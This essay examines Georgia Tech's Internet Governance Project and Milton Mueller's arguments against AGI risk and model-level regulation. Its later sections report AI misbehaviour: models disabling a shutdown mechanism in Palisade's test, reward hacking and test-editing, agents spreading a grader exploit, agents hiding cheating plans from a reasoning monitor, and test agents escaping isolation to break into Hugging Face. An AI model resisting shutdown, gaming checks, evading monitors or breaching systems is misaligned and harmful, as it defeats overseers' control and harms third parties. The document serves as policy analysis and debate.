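# The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech and its critique of AI risk politics

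## The Internet Governance Project and its view of AI as distributed computing

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) is a group of professors, postdoctoral researchers and students at Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy in Atlanta. It originally studied internet governance, which is the rules, standards and institutions that coordinate the internet, many of them outside governments. It now applies the same outlook to artificial intelligence. Its director, Milton Mueller, holds that "AI" is another use of networked computers rather than a separate technology, and that governments should regulate particular uses of it.

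### Origins, staff and funding

The IGP began in 2004 as a partnership between universities. Hans Klein's *LAUNCH of INTERNET GOVERNANCE PROJECT* lists two research centres at Syracuse University and one at Georgia Tech as its members. The five researchers on the team were Mueller, John Mathiason and Lee McKnight of Syracuse, Klein of Georgia Tech, and Marc Holitscher of the University of Zurich. The United Nations was reviewing how the world should run the internet, and the team's first job was to give a UN task force a map of the existing global rules. In 2015 Georgia Tech recruited Mueller, who brought the project and the postdoctoral researcher Brenden Kuerbis with him. The project would stay "independently funded and operated", according to Georgia Tech's *Internet Governance Project Comes to the School of Public Policy* (2015).

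The Internet Governance Project is a small group that writes papers and a blog, sends comments to governments and takes part in the bodies that run the internet. The programme of its ninth annual workshop, *Does AI Need Governance?* (2024), lists Mueller as director, Karim Farhat as assistant director, Kuerbis as research scientist, Jyoti Panday as researcher and regional director, and Seungtae Han as a doctoral student. Syracuse University reported on two workshops the group held at the first UN Internet Governance Forum, in Athens. In August 2026, Mueller discussed open AI models and the pace of innovation on the R Street Institute's podcast *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026).

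The Internet Governance Project's *About Us* page lists its funding sources as a first grant from the Ford Foundation in 2006, later research grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Next Generation Infrastructure foundation, and contributions from other foundations and private-sector organisations. The page gives no amounts and does not name the private donors, so a reader cannot tell from it how much of the money comes from technology companies.

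The IGP has also worked with the Institute for Humane Studies (IHS), a US nonprofit that supports classical liberal scholarship. According to IHS's *Governing AI in a Free Society*, IHS sponsored a workshop in November 2024 for scholars writing about "spontaneous and emergent order" in AI governance, and planned a second one for the following February with Mueller and Farhat. IHS invited the participating authors to apply for research grants, according to the IGP's *IGP collaborates with the Institute for Humane Studies* (2024). These grants are for individual authors, and neither notice mentions IHS funding for the IGP itself.

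The collaboration fits the group's openly stated politics. The Internet Governance Project favours competitive markets, open trade in information technology and governance "rooted in nonstate actors", and it opposes censorship and nationalism online. Mueller has called it an "advocacy policy analysis group". Its distrust of state control over AI predates the current models, and much of it comes from a long fight over the internet's domain name system.

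### The lesson of ICANN

A domain name has to lead to the same place wherever someone types it, so somebody must keep central registries of names and numbers. Until the late 1990s, a few computer scientists did this informally. As the internet became a business, they found themselves making decisions about trademarks and who could enter a market. The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or a UN agency to take over. In 1998 the registries went to a new private nonprofit corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), while the US Department of Commerce kept oversight.

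Mueller gives an unsentimental account of what followed in a long interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*. ICANN's leaders resisted elections to its board, isolated the critics who won seats, and later abolished the elections. Meanwhile, other governments complained that the US advocated private governance but kept final authority for itself. Their complaints grew louder at a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, and again in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight of ICANN if ICANN first reformed its accountability rules. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents warned that the plan would hand the internet to Russia and China, but it went through, and ICANN has operated without US government oversight since 2016.

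Mueller took part in this history as well as writing about it. According to Georgia Tech, he was appointed in 2014 to the group that coordinated the handover. The Internet Governance Project says that it was the earliest and most consistent advocate of the change, and that one of its papers helped shape the separate affiliate that now runs the registries.

Mueller draws his lesson in the book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), which has what he calls a "moderately happy ending". Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* summarises the case that a body outside the state can manage critical infrastructure and keep it largely out of geopolitical conflict. For example, ICANN refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. Mueller also lists ICANN's faults, including cumbersome policymaking and the controversy over an attempted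 sale of the .org registry. On AI, he warns that states tend to weaponise technology or use it for surveillance. He would rather explore industry self-regulation, new transnational arrangements, or multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share decisions without a treaty body in charge.

The ICANN precedent applies only partly to AI, and is more useful as a warning about states than as a model for governing AI. A company that wants to run a new top-level domain needs an entry in a single registry, which lets ICANN impose conditions by contract. AI developers need no such entry to reach their customers. It also took a government to make ICANN reform itself. Mueller conceded some of this to Hendrix, saying that purely private multistakeholder institutions do not look able to impose "hard forms of regulation", and that he did not know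 where the better balance would come from.

### The digital ecosystem

The AI debate that the IGP joined uses several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed machine that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers fear that AGI would bring one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and many proposals for new controls target them. Mueller considers AGI a myth, but his argument about distributed computing does not depend on that, because it concerns what makes up the things we already call AI.

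In the conference paper *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) proposed dropping the label "AI" and speaking of a digital ecosystem with four components: computing devices, networks, data and software. A chatbot, for example, needs all four. Its developer gathers text over networks, uses that text to train software on specialised chips, and sends the chatbot's answers to users over the same networks. Mueller claims that machine learning advanced as all four components advanced, and that scientists knew from the 1940s that computing held this potential.

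The journal *Telecommunications Policy* published the later version, *It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance*, in 2025. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, three short case studies trace large machine-learning applications back to the rise of the internet. Mueller argues that those applications provoked the same public concerns that AI does now, so the cause must be the growth of the digital ecosystem and not large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. He then examines which components five recent proposals to "govern AI" would have to control. He concludes that real control over AI capabilities requires control of all four components, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". He proposes regulating specific applications instead, which he expects to be freer and more effective.

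In practice, the authority responsible for cars would set the rules for software that steers them, and a medical regulator would judge software that reads scans. These bodies already know what harm looks like in their field and whom to hold responsible. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024) reports a related argument made at its 2024 workshop by Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Strait argued that a model's benefits and dangers depend on what people use it for and whom it affects, so safety is not a property "in" the model. He added that developers can game model evaluations, and that the results may not hold outside the test. At the same session Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, called regulation of models "wildly premature" but did not oppose it in principle.

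Mueller's historical cases can show that a concern is old, but his argument also depends on the problem having stayed the same size, which they cannot show. Fraud and break-ins existed before the internet, but the internet still changed which responses made sense. A control that was not worthwhile when an ability was rare may become worthwhile once the ability is easy to obtain.

The claim about total control is also too strong, at least for closed models, which run on the developer's own servers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. The ban ended on June 30. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) fairly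 criticizes the policy as incoherent, because an executive order issued ten days before the controls had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. But the government had shut off two frontier models with an order to one company, without needing to control the world's data, chips or networks.

Mueller's argument is much stronger for open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Mueller pointed out to Hendrix, when discussing people who want to keep the Chinese model DeepSeek out of their country, that "anybody can copy it". To stop the copying, a government really would have to police ordinary computers and networks.

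### When one model carries the danger everywhere

Rules for particular uses work well when the danger comes from the use. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way because a single model brings the same abilities to every use. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* puts breadth first among the ways in which advanced models differ from earlier technologies, and adds that people are still working out what the models can be used for. If one of those abilities is dangerous, dealing with it once, at the developer, may take less work than guarding against it everywhere it could appear.

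Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of this. Anthropic described the model on April 7, 2026, in a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), and withheld it from general release. On a user's instruction it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) relays the costs that Anthropic reported:

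| Task | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Under $20,000 for a thousand runs | Several dozen findings, one of them 27 years old |
| Scan of FFmpeg, a widely tested video program | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | A 16-year-old flaw that automated tests had hit five million times without catching |
| Turning a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack | Under $2,000 | Full control of the machine, in under a day |

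It is hard to see which use a regulator should address here. Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries, and the attacker may live in a country that does not enforce the law. An attacker looking for a flaw to exploit can ask the model for much the same thing as a defender looking for one to fix. The field of application is nearly all software.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos model to twelve partner organisations and more than forty others that maintain critical software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the partners, and reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. OpenAI soon gave its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited release, according to Chatham House's *In the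 face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, received access to Mythos, and the European Union was offered it after talks, but most of the world got neither model.

The IGP read all this as a change in the economics of bugs. Companies used to pay outside researchers large bounties because few people could find serious flaws. Now that flaws are cheap to find, the ability to confirm that a repair works is scarce. The IGP based this on tests in which Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from Georgia Tech and three other institutions, had ten combinations of AI models and coding tools repair 63 real software crashes. The best combinations produced correct patches for about 71% of them, up from about 52% a year earlier. Even with the best combinations, about 20% of patches passed every automated check but were wrong. Some, for instance,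 stopped an overflow by enlarging a block of memory without fixing the miscalculation that caused it. The IGP's post contains lines headed "Prompt:", apparently the writer's instructions to a chatbot, so a language model may have drafted part of the analysis.

On this reading, Glasswing mainly organises expertise. Apple, for example, knows better than any outsider whether a patch to its own system breaks something. The IGP calls the project a "transitional institution", useful for clearing a backlog of old flaws while the market adjusts but untenable once similar models spread. It also objects that Anthropic finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who gets the model, whereas separate parties do these jobs in the bounty market.

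That analysis is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Mueller's general rule. Glasswing is control at the level of the model, yet the Internet Governance Project accepted that the urgency of the moment justified "coordinated action outside normal market mechanisms". Its remaining disagreement with people who want to regulate models is about who should control access to the models, and for how long.

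The IGP's own figures support delaying Mythos Preview's wider release for a while. At the time of the post, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. If checking repairs is the slow step, keeping the model from attackers for some months would give maintainers valuable time to check. The value of that time depends on how much damage attackers could do. The AI Security Institute found that the model had so far shown its skill only against small, weakly defended systems, and left open whether it could beat active defenders. The Bank for International Settlements' *A Mythos moment?* (2026) judged that frontier models help both sides but that the costs may favour attackers.

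A gate like this is useful only for a short time. Anthropic itself expected comparable abilities to spread within six to eighteen months. By July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, as cited in Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments suggest China either has such models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. So the objection to Mueller succeeds only for abilities that are easy to misuse and slow to defend against, and only during the months when closed models alone have them. For a diagnostic tool or a car, regulating use still seems better than a gate, and once a model's weights are public, it may be the only option.

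Komaitis (2026) takes the history of the internet as seriously as Mueller does but reaches a different conclusion about testing. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* responds to a call by more than 30 countries for stronger controls on frontier AI. Like Mueller, Komaitis admires the way different organisations ran different parts of the internet, and he has doubts about a new international institution. But he calls mandatory testing of frontier models before release "essential", because governments otherwise depend on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

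## Mueller's case against general intelligence and independent machine goals

Besides hacking, some supporters of stronger controls on frontier models fear that a future system will outdo people at most mental work and pursue aims that nobody gave it. In the 2025 *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller traces this fear to three fallacies. Generality is the belief that a machine can have an all-purpose intelligence like a person's. Anthropomorphism is the belief that such a machine would have goals of its own, including a wish to survive. Omnipotence is the belief that greater intelligence would give it unlimited power over the physical world and human institutions.

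The article grew out of Mueller's 20-page white paper, *The Myth of AGI* (2024). The Internet Governance Project called the white paper "the first systematic evaluation" of the reasoning behind fears of AGI, an overstatement, since philosophers and computer scientists had argued over that reasoning for years. Georgia Tech publicised the journal article in January 2026, and news sites picked up the university's summary, sometimes with errors. AcademicJobs' *Powerful AI Poses No Existential Threat* gave the article a different title and named the wrong journal. Few researchers have replied directly. The most relevant objections come from people writing about AGI in general, such as Dan Hendrycks on its definition and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on machine goals.

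### Defining general intelligence

Some researchers use "AGI" for a machine that matches human intelligence, and others for one that surpasses it. Mueller objects that no agreed threshold separates either from the "narrow" AI that already exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Mueller cites, also hold that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). In NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction.

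*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to supply a threshold. It defines an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each of them. To make this measurable, it draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to go together. An evaluator tests the AI on ten broad abilities from the theory, using tasks adapted from human tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

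| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but nothing for memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The 33 people who wrote the test include some who disagree about where AI is heading, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who warns about extinction, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry's claims.

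However, the total depends on some debatable choices, such as giving speed at simple tasks the same weight as reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that although the psychological theory is older than the debate over AGI, adapting the tests, weighting them and deciding what counts as a pass are matters of discretion.

The definition has not ended the dispute either. In February 2026, Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* criticised a commentary in *Nature* claiming that large language models already are AGI. The commentary's standard was the breadth and depth that people show, not perfection. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replied to such claims that current systems still lack robustness and fail to generalise reliably beyond selected tests.

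Mueller is right that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for AGI. That is a good reason to keep the term out of a statute, but it does little to show that the danger is imaginary. Claude Mythos Preview could break into every major operating system, and people could recognize that without deciding whether it was generally intelligent. A system could become dangerous by being very good at a few things, even if it scored zero on others.

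### Learning without a clear measure of success

Mueller's better argument is about how machines learn, and he takes it from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener held that a machine can teach itself only if it has a clear measure of success.

Mueller's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself, and shifted towards the moves that led to wins. Every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, so the program could score its own play without human help. Running a school has no such score, because people disagree about what a good result would be and the results take years to appear. Mueller concludes that success at games is weak evidence that a machine could teach itself the open-ended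 tasks that general intelligence would have to include.

AI's recent results in mathematics are impressive, but they mostly fit Wiener's condition. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later, which contained a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. This shows great range within mathematics. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, which gives a model in training much the same signal as a finished game of chess. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

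The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with Mueller's argument. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz also quoted ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Working out an unstated goal is a step towards open-ended work, but each game has a definite winning state, and developers can build similar games to train on.

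Developers can also create a measure where none exists. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score. This is how chatbots learned to write polite letters and useful summaries, for which no proof checker exists. But the score only approximates what people want, and a model can learn to score well without doing the task well.

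A finding from November 2026 supports both Mueller and his critics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot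 fully check these findings.

The qualifier "well-specified" supports Mueller's case, because METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers and, as Lorica notes, it is uncertain how well the result carries over to messier work. But much AI research is itself well specified. A researcher can measure whether a program runs faster or whether a model predicts text more accurately. AI could therefore speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, even if it were bad at running a school.

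How far this could go is much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and the result depends mostly on that condition. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The disagreement with Mueller depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that nobody can check. No existing test settles that, partly because a test needs answers that someone can mark.

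### Whether goals require life

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. One way it fails is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the intended task. Mueller discusses a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to circle the course because that earned more points than winning the race. He sees this as evidence of a badly designed scoring system, not of a machine with a will of its own.

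Mueller goes further and holds that goals require life. On this view, a living thing has purposes because it has to keep itself alive, while a machine has nothing at stake and pursues only the goals people give it. He thinks people who say an AI "wants" to survive are projecting human feelings onto software.

The usual reply is that a system can pursue a goal without life or feeling. Saying that a chess program is trying to win means that it picks moves that lead to a win, and picks different ones when its opponent blocks the first plan. Wiener took this position in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), where he and two co-authors described a torpedo that steers towards its target as a machine with a purpose. A widely cited definition that Marcus quotes, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments and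 does not mention life.

Russell has shown how something like self-preservation could follow from an ordinary task. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once switched off, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any fear. Mueller's point about life does not answer this argument, because Russell never assumes that the robot cares whether it exists. Mueller can fairly ask, though, whether real systems behave this way.

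### The Palisade shutdown test

Mueller examines a 2025 experiment on this question by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade gave models from several companies a series of simple mathematics problems, warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished, and instructed them to allow this. Some OpenAI models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. In 100 runs each, Codex-mini ignored the instruction 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once.

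Mueller thinks the instructions conflicted. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and in a few runs the models followed the wrong instruction. This is a reasonable explanation of the original result, especially since the models complied in the great majority of runs. Palisade later responded to the objection by rewording the instructions so that allowing the shutdown clearly took priority. Some models still interfered in some runs, which suggests that ambiguity only partly explains the result.

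Even if conflicting instructions explained every case, the result would still matter, because people often give conflicting instructions and an off switch has to work when they do. People can also treat a disabled off switch as a fault without settling what the model "wanted".

Later evidence comes from models in daily use inside the companies that built them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents at these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This is a cautious claim about what the agents could have done, but it concerns agents already in use and does not depend on any of them being alive.

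### Contracts, loopholes and enforcement

Mueller also compares misaligned AI with gaps in laws and contracts. "Alignment gaps happen in all kinds of contexts, not just AI," he told Georgia Tech. He has watched clever companies satisfy the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so people revise the terms when a gap appears. He argues that computer scientists can likewise reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

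The comparison is a good one, and AI researchers have used it themselves. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed it in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), but they drew a less comforting lesson. Contracts with gaps work because courts supply missing terms, and because people care about their reputations and share a rough idea of what is fair, but a machine has none of this unless someone builds it in.

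An experiment by DeepMind researchers illustrates the difference. They set about a hundred AI agents to work on mathematics problems with a shared library of results. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents in one run had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because the researchers had given them no way to enforce the rule against it, and nothing served as a court.

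Mueller also writes that reward hacking has not appeared in production systems, meaning products that people use. This was already wrong when the article came out. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its system card described the model sometimes passing software tests by returning the expected answers or changing the tests instead of writing a general solution. Later that year, Anthropic reported an experiment with the training environments it uses for real products. Models that learned to reward hack there went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

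A more serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing agents on a difficult hacking benchmark and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *AI: the swarm is here*, baronca relays OpenAI's account that the agents remained narrowly focused on getting the benchmark's answers throughout. They fit Mueller's description of reward hacking quite well, since they were pursuing a score and showed no sign of a broader goal. They were still harmful, because they broke into a real company's systems even though this was a test and not a product.

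### Testing whether feedback corrects cheating

Mueller's reassurance depends on people seeing a system's faults and giving feedback that improves it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a version of this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told an agent that could not finish to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it wrote the forbidden kind of code to pass the faulty test.

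Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work and whether the record labelled that work as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
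| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |

Part of this supports Mueller. One sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Among team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. This looks like the mixed instructions he blamed in the Palisade test. Early feedback also reduced cheating. When the record carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

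The other results fit Mueller's argument less well. The automatic check was itself a form of feedback, and because it accepted the wrong work, the agents learned to cheat. Even when a cheat was rejected, its code stayed in the record, where other agents could still learn from it how to pass. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

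These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which discusses incidents outside such experiments, suggests that agents in one swarm probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The cheating also did not always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

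Models also differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain the gap between models. If so, developers can train a model not to cheat, much as Mueller expects. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

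Vaid did not retrain any models, so the experiments do not directly test Mueller's remark that computer scientists can reprogram a faulty machine. An earlier OpenAI study that Vaid describes tests it more directly. Researchers used a second model to check a coding agent's written reasoning for plans to cheat. This worked until they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. Retraining can fix a fault only if people can still detect it, and in this study the retraining made the cheating harder to detect.

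## Whether greater intelligence would give machines power over people

A system that pursues the wrong goal, and even hides this from its developers, must still affect the outside world to do much harm. The third fallacy Mueller alleges, omnipotence, is the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would always be able to do so. In *Artificial General Intelligence* he objects that a machine can act only through equipment that needs energy and supplies, and that physics limits how much it can compute. He adds that rising costs would curb its demand for resources, and that rival machines and organised people would resist it.

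### Effectors and supply chains

Effectors are the parts through which a system acts on its surroundings, such as a robot's arm. A chatbot has none of its own. Mueller points out that a machine trying to take over the world would need a great many of them, plus power stations to run them and mines, factories and repair crews to keep them working. All of these currently depend on people.

The usual reply is that a machine could use existing means of acting on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with an internet connection could get money, get people to work for it by paying or deceiving them, and break into other machines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that an AI without a body can control robots and laboratory equipment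 through a computer. He expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of such a system at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world's response time may slow them down.

Machines might not need to be smarter than people to gain power over them if there were enough copies. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares the machines to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

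One incident already supports part of this reply. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face over a network, without a body. But breaking into a computer is much easier than running a mine. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate when AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years.

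Lee's doubts come partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots would need much better hands and would have to work for years without constant repair. Lee adds that chip factories depend on knowledge that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

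Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems still takes tens of millions of people. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon cause human extinction and survive it. It is a weaker reason to think people would stay in charge, because an AI that needs workers only has to keep them alive and working. Lee himself thinks an AI could in theory direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse.

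### The physical limits of computation

Mueller also cites three limits from physics. The values below are rounded, and the first depends on the size and mass of the object.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein's | Information that a region of a given size and energy can hold | About 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres |
| Bremermann's | Speed at which a given mass can process information | About 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram |
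| Landauer's | Least energy needed to erase one bit | About 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |

Landauer's limit is the easiest to apply to a real computer. The minimum energy to erase one bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature (about 300 kelvin in a warm room) and ln 2 is about 0.693. The result is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so it can power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

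Landauer's limit rules out infinite computation with finite power, but it allows far more computation than the human brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at that power the limit would allow a computer about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is a rough assumption, matching the brain would take 10¹⁸ erasures a second, about one seven-thousandth of what the limit allows.

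Real chips are far less efficient than this, but their owners can supply them with more electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million human brains. The physical limits are therefore too high to settle the argument. They rule out literal omnipotence, but a machine could be dangerous long before it got near them. These figures don't show that more computation would produce more intelligence, or that intelligence would produce power over people.

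### The paperclip maker and its costs

Mueller's economic argument responds to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, including those people need to live, and turns them into paperclips. Mueller replies that each additional paperclip would bring less benefit, while metal and energy would become more expensive as the machine used them up, so at some point another paperclip would not be worth making.

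A business decides when to stop this way, but for Bostrom's machine the next paperclip is always worth the same, whether it has ten or ten trillion. The benefit of another paperclip would fall only if the designers had given the machine a different goal. For instance, if it valued *n* paperclips at the square root of *n*, the hundredth would add about 0.05 and the millionth only 0.0005.

Rising prices would not make a paperclip-making machine stop. If the cost of making a paperclip rises from $1 to $10, a machine with $1,000 can make a hundred instead of a thousand, but it still has a reason to spend all its money and look for more. Prices also restrain only an agent that has to buy what it uses, and a machine that can break into a data centre can take computing time without paying for it. Mueller's argument therefore depends on someone enforcing property rights against the machine, and whether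 anyone could do that depends on who has more power.

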